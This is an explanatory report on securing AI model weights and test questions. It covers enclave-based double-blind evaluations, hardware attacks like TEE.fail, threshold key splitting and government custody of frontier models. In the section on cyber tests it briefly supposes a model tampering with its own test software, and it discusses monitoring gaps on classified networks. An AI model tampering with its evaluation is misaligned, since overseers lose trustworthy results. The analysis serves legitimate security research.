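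To stop the owner from reading the data, the chip encrypts everything an enclave holds in working memory. It makes a temporary key for this each time the enclave starts and destroys the key when the enclave stops. Software inside the enclave encrypts whatever it writes to disk.

Proving which program is running takes more steps. Software loads in layers, from the firmware that starts the machine, through the operating system, to the application. Each layer computes a hash of the next before handing over control. A hash is a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the software at all. The chip signs the list of hashes to produce an attestation. The customer supplies a fresh random number for the chip to include, so the owner can't pass off an old attestation as a new one. The attestation also contains a public key that the enclave made when it started. The customer uses this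 key to encrypt the data, so only the enclave, which holds the matching private key, can open it.

A hash identifies a program but does not show what the program does. To check that, the customer needs public source code with a reproducible build, meaning that the code produces the same file every time anyone compiles it. The customer can then compile the code, compute the file's hash and compare it with the hash in the attestation. Customers who lack the skill can rely on someone else who has done this, and one honest person who gets a different hash is enough to expose a substitution.

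The program must also protect the confidential data it handles. If it allowed remote login, an administrator could change the program after an accurate attestation. Operating systems for enclaves therefore disable remote login, the keyboard and the screen, and the applications have little or no ability to send messages out.

The lowest layers of a processor's software are closed, so the customer still has to trust Intel or AMD for them. Large AI models also need graphics processors (GPUs), and the first of these to support enclaves was NVIDIA's H100. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) found open source code for only one component of NVIDIA's system and pieced together the rest from scattered documents and experiments. Trask and colleagues therefore describe the guarantee as conditional on the cloud company and the chip manufacturer not colluding.

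### A test, step by step

An enclave on its own protects one customer from the cloud company, but a test needs to protect two customers of the same machine from each other. In the textbook example, two millionaires want to know which of them is richer without revealing their bank balances. They agree on a short program that takes two numbers, outputs which is larger and deletes both. Each checks the attestation to confirm that the enclave is running that program, then submits their balance.

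An AI test is harder because both sides also bring code that they may not want to show. The code that runs a model reveals much of the model's design, and the grading code may reveal the tester's methods. *Double Blind Evals* relies on the fact that this code consists of small standard operations, such as adding two tables of numbers, which contain no trade secrets. Each side may black out parts of its code if a checking program confirms that the hidden parts use only operations on an agreed list. Nothing on the list can send data out of the enclave, so a tester can approve code without reading all of it.

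With PySyft, OpenMined's software, a test runs as follows:

1. One side starts the enclave and pays for it. This gives that side one special power, which is to switch the enclave off.
2. Both sides request an attestation and check it.
3. If their code has to fit together closely, each side gives the other a dummy version of its model or questions to practise on.
4. The developer sends in the weights and the code that runs them. The tester sends in the questions and any grading code.
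5. Each side reviews the other's code, with its blacked-out parts, and approves it. The enclave runs nothing until both have approved.
6. The enclave puts the questions to the model and releases the results to whichever side the two agreed on beforehand.
7. The enclave shuts down, and its temporary key disappears with it.

At the end of the test, the tester has the results and the developer still has the only copy of the weights. The tester never had custody, because it can't query the model again without the developer's approval.

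Hiding the questions from the developer removes one protection, because the developer can't notice if a tester, or a thief with the tester's login, misuses a model whose safeguards are off. The developer would have to build limits into the approved code instead, such as a cap on the number of questions.

### The 2024 pilot

In the first trial, OpenMined worked with staff from AISI and Anthropic on a deliberately small test, described in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues. GPT-2, an old model that anyone can download, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows of a biology data set called CAMEL-bio stood in for AISI's confidential questions. The enclave ran in Microsoft's cloud on an AMD processor and an H100, and services run by Microsoft and NVIDIA checked the attestation.

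Writing, approving and running the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Moving the material into the enclave, running it and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. The participants spent nearly all the rest agreeing on what to run, even though the test had only five rows. They also found that the process exposed them to too much technical detail, and wanted something as simple as the padlock browsers show beside a secure address.

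The researcher could see GPT-2's whole architecture, which a developer would want to hide in a real test. Neither organisation had anything to lose, so the pilot couldn't show whether their lawyers and security staff would trust an enclave with a real secret. OpenMined conceded this in its announcement of the second pilot, *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

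### The 2026 pilot

Google announced the 2026 pilot on 27 August, and the partners released their technical report the same day. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, whose weights Google has never released. It ran in Google's cloud, in an enclave that combined an Intel processor with a single H100.

Two organisations tested it. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), an American nonprofit, used questions from AILuminate, a safety benchmark produced by the consortium MLCommons. The questions came from a reserve set that no model had processed, and covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and hate speech. AVERI encrypted the questions, decrypted the answers and had its staff grade them. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private questions, designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore.

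The public learned nothing about Gemini from either test. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI gave Google a confidential report and the partners published only the method. AVERI took no payment for the work, though it accepts free API use from Google DeepMind and other developers. The technical report is the fullest account of the pilot, but it was written by people who wanted the pilot to succeed. Half of its 30 authors list Google as an affiliation, including the lead author, Andrew Trask, who also belongs to OpenMined.

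Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead at under 5%. They took this figure from NVIDIA's own 2023 account of the H100 and did not measure it in the pilot. They consider the overhead minor compared with the time people spend on legal agreements and code review, which remains the main obstacle, as in 2024.

The 2026 pilot improved on the 2024 one because both sides brought something they really wanted to protect, but Google risked less than the testers did. The weights stayed inside Google's own cloud, and although Google calls Flash-Lite "frontier class", it had introduced the model as the fastest and cheapest member of the Gemini 2.5 family.

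### What the testers had to take on trust

The technical report describes three gaps. One is that the partners couldn't inspect all the code or check it against the agreed list, because the software for running Gemini includes Google's own versions of some operations. Replacing them all with open-source ones would have been too much work for the project. AVERI knew about this limitation and accepted it.

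The enclave's operating system is not a reproducible build either. Google publishes the source code and the expected hashes, and outsiders have validated the build process. But each build uses private signing keys, so nobody outside Google can produce an identical file. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation.

These gaps all leave the tester more exposed than the developer. Hidden code could in principle have copied the questions, the testers couldn't rebuild the operating system that was meant to prevent this, and the company vouching for the arrangement was Google, from which they wanted to keep the questions. Google's announcement, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), states that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". The technical report supports a weaker claim, that Google could not have seen them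 without deliberately cheating. That is still valuable, because the more common worry is that questions will leak into training data by accident, and the pilot made this much less likely.

Isaac and colleagues say the method will be particularly important for users such as government bodies, and NIST is collaborating with OpenMined on evaluations that use PySyft. A government testing a model with classified questions would want further safeguards. Its officials would at least need to inspect all the code and verify the attestation themselves, and they could do both without the weights.

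### Physical attacks on enclaves

Within a few weeks in autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks on enclaves: Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. (TEE stands for trusted execution environment, engineers' term for an enclave.) In each, the attacker fits a small device between the processor and its memory. Battering RAM and WireTap worked only on an older type of memory. TEE.fail worked on the type in current servers and affected the latest protections from Intel, AMD and NVIDIA, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025). The attacker also needs control of the operating system, which the machine's owner normally has.

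Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built the device described in *TEE.fail* from second-hand parts for under $1,000. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. The processors they attacked always encrypt the same data at the same place in memory in the same way, so the researchers could recognise repeated patterns and work out secret keys from them without breaking the encryption itself.

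Most damagingly, the researchers extracted the key that an Intel machine used to sign its attestations, even though the machine had every security update installed. They could then sign a false attestation for any computer, including one with no enclave. They also passed NVIDIA's checks by presenting an attestation from somebody else's machine as their own. A developer deceived in this way would see a valid signature and send the weights to an ordinary computer, whose owner could copy them.

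AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigation, because its enclaves were never meant to withstand physical attacks. Intel also promised no fix, and maintained in *TEE.fail* (2025) that such attacks are out of scope. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that a software update can't change how its current processors encrypt memory. The researchers expect such attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

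The manufacturers' position is reasonable for a bank that rents computers from a large cloud company and mainly fears hackers, but much less helpful to someone who uses an enclave because they don't trust the operator. Chuang and colleagues suggest that customers confirm that a machine is in a secure data centre, or accept only listed chips in known locations. Either measure would stop a stranger with a forged attestation, but the customer would still have to trust whoever runs the building.

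Both pilots used kinds of processor protection that the TEE.fail attack defeated, AMD's in 2024 and Intel's in 2026. The 2026 report doesn't include physical attacks in its list of gaps. It also states that a cloud company could not recover the data by physically inspecting the memory, a claim that is too strong given TEE.fail.

### From one chip to many

An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights of the Chinese model Kimi K3, at 2.8 terabytes, would fill 35 H100s. When a model is spread over many chips, the chips constantly pass intermediate results to each other, so the links between them need protection too.

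The H100 is poorly suited to testing inside secure enclaves. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), it doesn't encrypt its memory or its direct links to other H100s, so secure traffic between them has to go through the main processor. NVIDIA has since offered a protected mode for machines with eight H100s, and its next generation of chips, Blackwell, encrypts the direct links.

Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured how that encryption affects performance. They ran the same models on one machine with eight B200 chips, first with the protections on and then with them off.

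| Work | Loss of speed with protections on |
|---|---|
| Running a model on one chip, well configured | Under 1% |
| Running a 229-billion-weight model on four chips | About 1.5% |
| Running the same model on eight chips | About 3% |
| Running a model with badly configured software | 30 to 40% |
| Training a model on eight chips | 10 to 13% |

The authors work for Confidential.ai, and they measured speed without checking whether the protections work. Still, their comparison is careful, and it suggests that the slowdown from encryption is no reason to refuse a test on a single machine.

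The largest models don't fit comfortably on one machine with eight B200s. Such a machine has about 1.46 terabytes of usable memory, roughly half of what Kimi K3 needs at one byte per weight. At half a byte per weight, K3's weights would just fit, leaving almost no memory for running the model. Asad and Grunseid did not measure the links between machines, which they consider harder to protect without losing speed.

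Newer hardware may avoid the problem by making the protected unit bigger. NVIDIA advertises enclave protection across a whole rack of 72 chips in its Vera Rubin system, and SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in June that the design encrypts data as it moves between them. If each chip had only as much memory as a B200, the rack would hold about 13 terabytes. But encryption doesn't hide when the chips send messages or how many they send. In their account of the 2024 pilot, Trask and colleagues warned that such timings could reveal proprietary details of a model, and that this needed study before anyone built large clusters of enclaves.

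### Tests that don't yet fit

A fixed list of questions suits an enclave best, and both pilots used such a list. Most of AISI's cyber tests don't work this way. An agent that attacks a practice network needs tools and connections to many other computers, while an enclave is safe partly because its software can connect to almost nothing. The tester would have to put the practice network inside the protected system too, or allow an outside connection through which either side's secrets might leak.

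Trask and colleagues speculate that enclaves could make cyber tests safer. If a model tampered with its own test software, they write, the hash would stop matching the attestation and the enclave would halt immediately. But they also write that the enclave measures each layer of software as it loads, and that someone who got in afterwards could change a program that had already passed. Detecting a model's tampering as it happens would require continual measurement, which the pilot did not demonstrate.

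White-box tests are also awkward because a tester who wants to record the activity inside a model has to know enough about its architecture to say where to look, and the developer wants to keep those details secret. Detailed recordings could also leak information about the weights from the enclave. Trask and colleagues propose software that would let testers specify such measurements without seeing the design, but this is still future work. For now, developers give a few trusted people direct access to the weights, for instance by having them work as employees.

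Tests of safeguards lose some of their value if the developer can't watch. An enclave lets the tester choose what to disclose, but if the tester discloses nothing, the developer can't use the results to fix any faults. Some safeguards, such as closing the accounts of suspicious users, are part of the company's wider service and wouldn't be inside the enclave. An attestation of the software also doesn't establish whether the weights inside are those of the model on sale.

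### Who has custody of the weights

Whether an enclave test adds a custodian depends on who runs the machine and on whether that operator could break into the enclave.

| Who runs the machine | Whose secret the operator could expose | Custodians if the enclave holds | Custodians if the operator breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | The tester's | Developer | Developer |
| An independent cloud company | Both sides' | Developer | Developer and cloud company |
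| The state that is testing the model | The developer's | Developer | Developer and state |

In the 2026 pilot, Google was the developer, the cloud company and the verifier. It already had custody of Gemini, and a failure of the enclave could not have given custody to AVERI or Singapore because neither had access to the hardware. The pilot is therefore good evidence that testers will entrust their questions to a developer's enclave, but not that a developer will entrust its weights to an enclave in someone else's building.

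When a government runs the enclave in its own data centre, the risk shifts from its test questions to the developer's weights, which are now in a place the developer can't enter. As long as the enclave is secure, the government has only encrypted data and the power to switch the machine off, so it doesn't have custody of the weights. But an attack that a hobbyist can mount for $1,000 would be easy for an intelligence agency, which also has all the time and physical access it wants. The enclave's guarantee also depends on the operator and manufacturer not working together. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are all American companies, and the American government may be able to pressure both manufacturer and operator.

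With today's hardware, a developer should therefore treat a state that hosts the enclave as a potential custodian. The state could copy the weights only while they are in the machine, which is safer than leaving it a permanent copy, but any copy made during a test would be permanent too. Ordinary physical precautions would help a good deal, since the known attacks require opening the machine. The two sides could choose a data centre that belongs to neither, inspect the hardware together beforehand, and each keep an engineer in the room until the test is over. The developer can also withhold the key to the weights until the enclave has attested itself, but this does not protect against a forged attestation.

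## Splitting the keys to a model among several parties

A developer may release the key to its weights only to an enclave that has passed attestation, but it still makes every decision alone, and a thief or disloyal employee needs only that one key. Threshold key control splits the key among n holders so that any t of them can use it together, but no smaller group can. No single holder has custody of the weights, so a government could hold a share and help decide when the key is used without being able to take the model by itself.

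### Shamir's method

The standard way to split a key comes from Shamir's 1979 paper *How to Share a Secret*. Shamir considers eleven scientists who want a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. With ordinary padlocks, they would need 462 locks, and each scientist would have to carry 252 keys. Shamir's method instead gives each scientist one point on a curve, and any six points are enough to reconstruct the curve and recover the key.

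Suppose the key is the number 7, and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. Whoever sets up the scheme draws a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at 7 and has a random slope, say 3. The height of the line at x is 7 + 3x, and each holder receives one point on it.

| Holder | x | Height of the line |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | 1 | 10 |
| Government body | 2 | 13 |
| Independent party | 3 | 16 |

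Two points determine a straight line. If the developer and the independent party compare their points, they can work out that the line rises by 6 over two steps, or 3 per step. The key is one step back from the developer's 10, so it is 7. With only its own point, the developer could draw a line to any number on the axis, so it can't tell which number is the key.

With ordinary arithmetic, a single share still reveals something about the key. If the developer knew the slope was a positive whole number, it could work out from its share that the key was below 10. Shamir avoids this by keeping only the remainder after dividing by a large prime number, as a clock keeps only the remainder after dividing by 12. Every possible key is then equally likely to a holder with too few shares.

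A threshold of three needs a curve with one more term, such as 7 + 3x + 2x². Many such curves pass through any two points, but only one passes through three. In general, a threshold of t needs a curve with t − 1 random terms added to the key. The curve has many points, so there can be many more holders than the threshold requires.

An important holder can have more than one point. This might suit a developer that won't let two outsiders open its model on their own. With a threshold of three, the developer could hold two points and each outsider one. The developer would then need one outsider to open the model, while the two outsiders together would be one point short.

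The holders can also replace their shares without changing the key by switching to a new curve that starts from the same number. A thief who stole one share last year and another this year couldn't combine them, because they would be points on different curves.

### A model under a shared key

An encryption key is tiny compared with the weights it protects, so the parties can split the key and leave the encrypted file in one piece. A government test under a two-of-three key could run as follows:

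1. The developer encrypts a copy of the weights, splits the key into three shares, keeps one, sends out the other two and destroys the key.
2. The encrypted file goes to the data centre where the test will take place. A thief who copies it there can't read it.
3. The machine's secure enclave sends the holders an attestation of the software it is running.
4. Each holder checks that this is the agreed program, for example one that asks the model 500 questions and releases only the answers. Holders who approve send their shares in a form that only that enclave can read.
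5. Once two shares arrive, the enclave reassembles the key, decrypts the weights and runs the test.
6. The enclave shuts down, which erases the key and the readable weights from its memory.

The complete key exists at two points, when the developer creates it and when the enclave reassembles it. Newer methods can avoid both. In *HE-OFT* (2026), a research system for fine-tuning models on encrypted data, the holders generate a key jointly and nobody ever assembles it. If enough holders cooperate, they can convert encrypted data so that only one chosen recipient, which could in principle be an enclave, can decrypt it.

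### The chances of theft and of a lockout

Suppose that each holder independently has a 5% chance (an invented figure) of being compromised over some period. If five organisations have full copies, the weights stay safe only if none of the five is compromised, and the chance of that is 0.95⁵, or 77.4%. The chance of theft is therefore 22.6%. For n copies, each with an independent chance p of theft, it is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

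To steal a two-of-three key, a thief has to compromise at least two of the three holders. If each holder independently has a 5% chance of being compromised, the probability is 3 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.95 for exactly two holders and 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 for all three. These add up to about 0.7%. The same method gives about 0.12% for a three-of-five key.

Holders may also be unavailable when a legitimate user needs them, because they have lost their shares, gone out of business or refused to take part. The last column of the table assumes that each holder has a 5% chance of being unavailable, again independently of the others.

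| Arrangement | Chance of theft | Chance that nobody can use the weights |
|---|---|---|
| One full copy | 5% | 5% |
| Five full copies | 22.6% | 0.00003% |
| Two-of-three key | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Three-of-five key | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| Five-of-five key | 0.00003% | 22.6% |

A key that requires all five of its holders to take part is almost impossible to steal, but it fails more than one time in five because any one holder can lock out the rest. In 2025, the International Association for Cryptologic Research, a society of professional cryptographers, locked itself out of its own election results because it had split the key among three trustees and required all three to take part. One of them lost his share, so the association had to annul the election and hold another with a two-of-three key, according to Schneier on Security's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (2025).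 The association had worried more about two trustees colluding than about locking itself out, according to heise online's *WTF*, but it accepted the risk of collusion when it adopted the new key.

A lost share would be less serious for a model, because the developer could usually encrypt another copy. Refusal is the bigger problem, particularly for a government that wants to use the model in a crisis, when each holder's chance of refusing may be far higher than 5%. If it were 20%, a key that needs all five shares would fail 67% of the time, one that needs two of three about 10%, and one that needs three of five about 6%.

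The theft figures for shared keys also hold only if nobody keeps a readable copy elsewhere. A developer that sells access to a model has readable copies on its own servers, which the shared key does not protect. If the developer keeps its own copy and puts a second one under a two-of-three key for the government's use, the chance of theft is about 5.2%, nearly all of it from the developer's own copy. Giving the government a full copy instead would raise the chance to 9.75%, so the shared key removes nearly all the risk that a second copy would add.

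### Holders who answer to the same government

These sums are wrong if a single event can compromise two holders. Suppose the developer and the government body are in the same country, and a court there can order the developer to hand over its share. The government then effectively has two shares, enough to open a two-of-three key.

If two holders are always compromised together, with a 5% chance, the risk of theft with a two-of-three key rises from 0.7% to 5%, the same as for a single copy. A three-of-five key is safer because the thief still needs a third share, but its risk rises from 0.12% to 0.7%, which is no better than a two-of-three key with independent holders.

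A probability, even 5%, poorly describes the risk from a government that has decided to take a model and has the legal power to do so, because the outcome depends little on chance. In a recent case of a government compelling a developer, an American directive led Anthropic to switch off two models in June 2026. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* dates the directive to 12 June, and RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* calls it a direct expression of the grip the United States can exert on any AI laboratory. The directive didn't demand the models' weights, so it is better evidence that a government can stop a holder from taking part than that it can make one hand over its share of the key.

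If a key is split among five holders and any three can open the model, a government that controls three holders can open it alone and can also keep everyone else out. Either power can defeat the purpose of sharing the key. Whoever chooses the holders should therefore check which governments have power over each organisation, and ensure that no government has power over more than two.

If all the holders keep their shares in the same make of secure storage, one flaw could also expose every share. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for protecting models from the most capable states, addresses a similar problem in networks by requiring at least two encryption devices from different suppliers on every link between sites. Key holders could likewise buy storage for their shares from different suppliers.

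### While the model is running

Splitting the key protects weights in storage, but a model has to be decrypted to run. Thiergart and colleagues note that sensitive data must be unencrypted during computation, which makes a chip's processing cores an attractive target for a physical attacker. The machine's owner may also be able to defeat the enclave, as the attacks published in 2025 showed. Once enough key holders have approved a run, anyone who breaks into the machine can copy the whole model, and the holders can't withdraw their approval.

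A test that lasts an afternoon exposes the decrypted weights only briefly. But a ministry that uses a model every day would keep it decrypted for months, and during that time the split key would protect only stored copies.

Thiergart and colleagues would add a physical limit on how fast data can leave the part of the network that holds the weights. At one megabyte a second, which is still enough for a great deal of text, the 2.8 terabytes of a model the size of Kimi K3 would take 32 days to get out. This would help against hackers who came in over the network, but much less against a state that owned the building and could carry equipment out.

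Another approach requires every party's consent each time the model runs. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) calls this shared model governance and lists three ways to do it. With homomorphic encryption, a computer works on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. With secure multiparty computation, each party works on a fragment of every number that is meaningless on its own, and the parties combine their results at the end. With model splitting, each party gets some of the weights in readable form.

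Martic, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting*, ruled out homomorphic encryption and multiparty computation for training large models because both were too slow. They cited overheads for each multiplication of more than 1,000 times with homomorphic encryption and more than 24 times with multiparty computation, plus heavy traffic between the parties. Those figures are old, and *HE-OFT* shows that researchers can now fine-tune on encrypted data. But its encrypted numbers can go through only a limited series of multiplications before they have to be refreshed, and every key holder must take part in the refresh. One absent holder could therefore stop a long calculation, even if fewer holders were enough to decrypt the result.

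Martic and colleagues preferred model splitting, which is much faster. One party might hold the model's first layer and another the rest, so that neither could run the model alone. The risk is that one party could retrain the part it lacks. To test how hard this would be, the researchers trained several small models to recognise images or play games, wiped one layer and measured how much training it took to restore the original performance. The difficulty depended more on which layer was missing than on how many weights it contained. The game-playing models were also harder to restore, partly because an attacker lacked the trained model's record of play.

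The test assumed an attacker who had all the original training data, which an outside thief would probably lack, but Martic and colleagues thought much faster ways of retraining probably existed. A government and a developer might accept that uncertainty for a model of modest value, but it is a poor basis for protecting one that a hostile state would spend heavily to complete.

### What developers do now

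Developers already require two people to approve access to weights, though both usually work for the same company. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a system in which an employee who needs the weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time. The permission expires automatically. A stolen employee account is therefore less likely to expose the weights.

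This is an approval process inside one organisation, and management or a court with jurisdiction over the company could overrule both employees. Anthropic also said that the protections it introduced with this system were not meant to stop sophisticated insiders or states that specifically targeted the company. The Frontier Model Forum's *Foundational Security Practices* recommends similar controls, which require a minimum number of people to agree, to limit the harm a careless or malicious employee can do.

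Thiergart and colleagues go further and would require two authorised people to approve operations on the most sensitive models and on the keys that protect them. At least one of the two must have passed the strictest vetting. A company could enforce this by splitting the key or by building the approvals into its software. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft, which is a first version and not binding. It aims to make this level of protection possible by 2028 or 2029.

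None of these measures gives a government or an independent body a share of the key.

### Plans for joint control

Some proposals would build shared control into the chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a design in which each powerful AI chip sits in a tamper-proof box with a small supervisor processor that monitors every instruction and data transfer. According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the supervisor's rules could change only if enough parties, named in advance, authorised it. For example, a developer and a government could agree that a machine would run one model for certain purposes, and neither could change that alone.

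Such a chip could keep enforcing the rules while the model was running, which a shared key can't do. But these chips are still only proposals. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* calls them "conceptual", and *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), which also argues for them, lists the technical difficulty of building them among their limitations.

The most detailed plan for holding a model jointly is *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought. It describes a group of countries building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The plan is based on Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network. In an online discussion of *Intelsat as a Model for International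 AGI Governance*, one participant notes that Intelsat shared all its technical information, whereas an AI project could give its members encrypted pieces of the weights.

The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Each would hold part of the encrypted weights, and two thirds of the founders, or six of the nine, would have to agree to decrypt them. With the same invented 5% figures, the chance of theft would be about one in 870,000, and the chance that too few founders could take part would be about 0.06%.

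The founders would not be independent, though, because five of them belong to the Five Eyes, a long-standing intelligence alliance led by the United States. Together, those five could block any decryption, and they would need only one more country to carry one out.

The United States would have 52% of the votes and could decide most questions alone. Major decisions, such as deploying a model or releasing its weights, would need two thirds of the votes and two thirds of the founders. Forethought proposes the shared key partly to stop the United States from seizing the project once the project had built AGI. But half of the data centres would be on American soil, and a model running there would be readable on those machines. Forethought also proposes kill switches for the data centres, which the leaders of every founding country could use. The switches could stop the project's machines but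 could not delete a copy of the model that someone had already taken elsewhere.

Forethought presents all this as work in progress. It expects many of the details to be wrong and would split the weights only "if technically feasible".

### The Thor missiles

Britain and the United States once shared control of nuclear missiles in this way. On 22 February 1958 they signed an agreement to station American Thor missiles in Britain, as *The Other Other Missiles of October* (Twigge and Scott, 2000) recounts. The Royal Air Force operated the 60 missiles, and American officers controlled the warheads. A launch required two physical keys. The British key started the launch sequence, and the American key armed the warhead. Orders reached the two sides through separate chains of command, and each government could prevent a launch. This was in effect a two-of-two key. The governments wanted that veto,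 but it makes such a key a poor choice for routine work.

The dual-key locks were less reliable than the agreement. In 1960 a British officer accidentally armed a missile by leaning on the American keyhole, and the manufacturer and the US Air Force had to correct the fault in every missile. Another British officer said that looking for ways round the dual key was "a game we all played", apparently with good intentions. Twigge and Scott think a British crew could perhaps have armed a missile in a crisis without American consent. The reverse was almost inconceivable, because only one American took part in each launch.

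The demand for speed also weakened the separation between the two sides. Under the first plan, the warheads would have been stored away from the missiles, and preparing a launch would have taken 24 to 57 hours. But British intelligence expected no more than 24 hours' warning of a heavy Soviet attack. A decision in May 1960 to keep the warheads on the missiles cut the preparation time to 15 minutes. Christian Herter, the American secretary of state, was warned that the United States could hardly claim exclusive custody of a warhead on another country's missile when its only real control was one of the two keys. A government that needs instant answers from an AI model would have a similar reason to keep the weights decrypted, and the developer might then doubt that it still had sole custody.

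The arrangement lasted until the last Thors left service in August 1963, and Twigge and Scott found no sign that any British crew had considered an unauthorised launch. This is encouraging evidence that two governments can share control of a weapon for several years, but these two were close allies, and neither ever tried to launch a missile against the other's wishes.

The comparison with AI models fails mainly because weights, unlike missiles, can be copied. Each Thor launch required both keys, and a crew that bypassed the American lock would have gained one missile, and everyone would soon have noticed it was gone. Once the key holders have unlocked a model's weights, someone who copies them never needs the keys again, and the holders may never find out. An ordinary API account is closer to the Thor arrangement in this respect than a shared key is, because the developer can refuse each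 new request.

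## Frontier models on classified government networks

An agency that wants to use a frontier model on a network cut off from the public internet needs someone to bring in a copy of the weights. American agencies have obtained closed models in two ways. OpenAI delivered one to a nuclear weapons laboratory, which runs it on its own supercomputer, and Anthropic supplied others through companies that run platforms on classified systems. The second arrangement led to a public dispute in 2026 over whether a supplier may limit what the military does with its model.

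### OpenAI's model at Los Alamos

In January 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory announced that it would install OpenAI's newest reasoning models on its Venado supercomputer. It planned to move Venado to a classified network and share it with the country's two other main nuclear weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. OpenAI would work with Microsoft on the deployment, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories*.

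The weights of o3, then OpenAI's latest model, arrived that May. OpenAI's representatives carried them in locked metal briefcases, accompanied by armed security, according to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, which Joshua Keating wrote after visiting the laboratory in January 2026. Delivering the weights by hand avoided sending them over a network where they could have been intercepted.

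Venado is in the laboratory's computing building, with the other machines that the high-performance computing staff maintain. A private contractor, Triad National Security, manages the laboratory for NNSA, the agency that tested Claude for nuclear weapons knowledge. The people in charge of OpenAI's weights are therefore mostly contractor employees who work on government machines under government security rules.

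Researchers first used Venado for many kinds of science. By the end of August 2025 it was on the classified network, which cut off some of those projects. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) said scientists would now use it to study subjects including the ageing of plutonium and safeguards against biological threats.

The United States last exploded a nuclear device in 1992, so its weapons scientists rely on simulations and on records from more than 1,000 earlier tests. They can use the model with that material on the classified network, but could never send it to OpenAI's servers. Mike Lang, director of the laboratory's National Security AI Office, suggested to Vox that AI tools might eventually help find a less sensitive explosive or make weapon components cheaper to manufacture. Vox did not report any weapons result that the model had produced.

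Staff use the model from their desktop computers, much as the public uses ChatGPT. Demand was immediately overwhelming. "I was surprised how fast people became dependent on it," said Gary Grider, the laboratory's director for high-performance computing.

By late 2026 Los Alamos National Laboratory had marked a year of the partnership and reported that the laboratories were using the models more. It was also preparing two new supercomputers, Mission for weapons research and Vision for less secret science. Vox had expected both to start work in summer 2026, but in July NNSA (2026) still described them as planned.

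### Custody on Venado

The laboratory can run the model because the weights are on its machine. The network is closed, so OpenAI can't refuse a request or switch the model off from outside. If OpenAI objected to something the laboratory did, it would have to rely on its contract.

It is less certain whether the laboratory can copy or alter the weights. Venado's chips need them in readable form to produce answers, so an administrator with full control of the machine could ordinarily copy the files or fine-tune the model. A contractual ban on copying would not remove that ability, but OpenAI could have made copying and fine-tuning harder by sealing the weights in a secure enclave and keeping the key. Neither the laboratory's announcements nor Vox's report mentions such protection or states whether the contract permits fine-tuning.

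Los Alamos therefore became a custodian of o3 when it loaded the weights, at least for running the model and probably for all three abilities. Scientists at Livermore and Sandia who only send questions to Venado are not custodians. The Los Alamos case is unusually clear public evidence of a developer handing a closed frontier model to a state institution, and the published accounts of government testing contain nothing comparable.

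The added risk was probably modest. The laboratory already guards data about nuclear weapons, so a thief would have to get into the site or recruit an insider. The copy has also lost much of its value, because a model from spring 2025 is far behind the best ones of late 2026. But the laboratory has the same reason to want newer models, and each delivery would again give thieves something worth stealing.

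The new supercomputers will use NVIDIA's Vera Rubin system, which might let developers deliver their weights more safely. A developer could ask the laboratory to run its model inside the system's enclaves, so that the laboratory's own administrators could not access the weights without mounting a physical attack.

Los Alamos may also want to build models as well as run other people's. *A National AI Initiative to Solve Key Challenges in Security and Science* (2026), an August factsheet from Los Alamos National Laboratory, proposes using the laboratory's data, including records of weapons tests, to build frontier-class models for defence and research. A company could not train on those records in its ordinary data centres. If the laboratory trained a model from scratch, the state would have custody of the weights from the beginning. Fine-tuning an existing model would be far cheaper, but the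 laboratory would need a developer's weights in a form it could alter.

### Claude Gov and its hosts

Anthropic took a different approach with Claude Gov, a family of models for American national-security agencies. The fullest account of how these models work on closed networks is Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in April in its lawsuit against the Pentagon. The brief is advocacy, and its technical claims come largely from Anthropic's side of the case, so it is better evidence of how the company describes the system than of exactly how the system works.

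Claude Gov has different safeguards from the commercial models, which may refuse to work with classified material. Anthropic began working with the Pentagon in 2024. After an 18-month review, the government gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance, and in July 2025 the two sides signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

The military reached Claude through the platforms of other companies, which Anthropic calls partners. One was Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to the armed forces. The brief does not identify who owned or ran each server. A cloud company such as Amazon may have run the machines while Palantir supplied the software that officers used.

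Anthropic says that once its model is on a classified network, the company can't access it, see how anyone uses it or turn it off remotely. Nor can the company run the classifiers that would flag a dangerous request. Any monitoring is up to the agency and its contractors. Anthropic engineers with security clearances could work on a deployed model only if the Pentagon gave them access, and then under its supervision.

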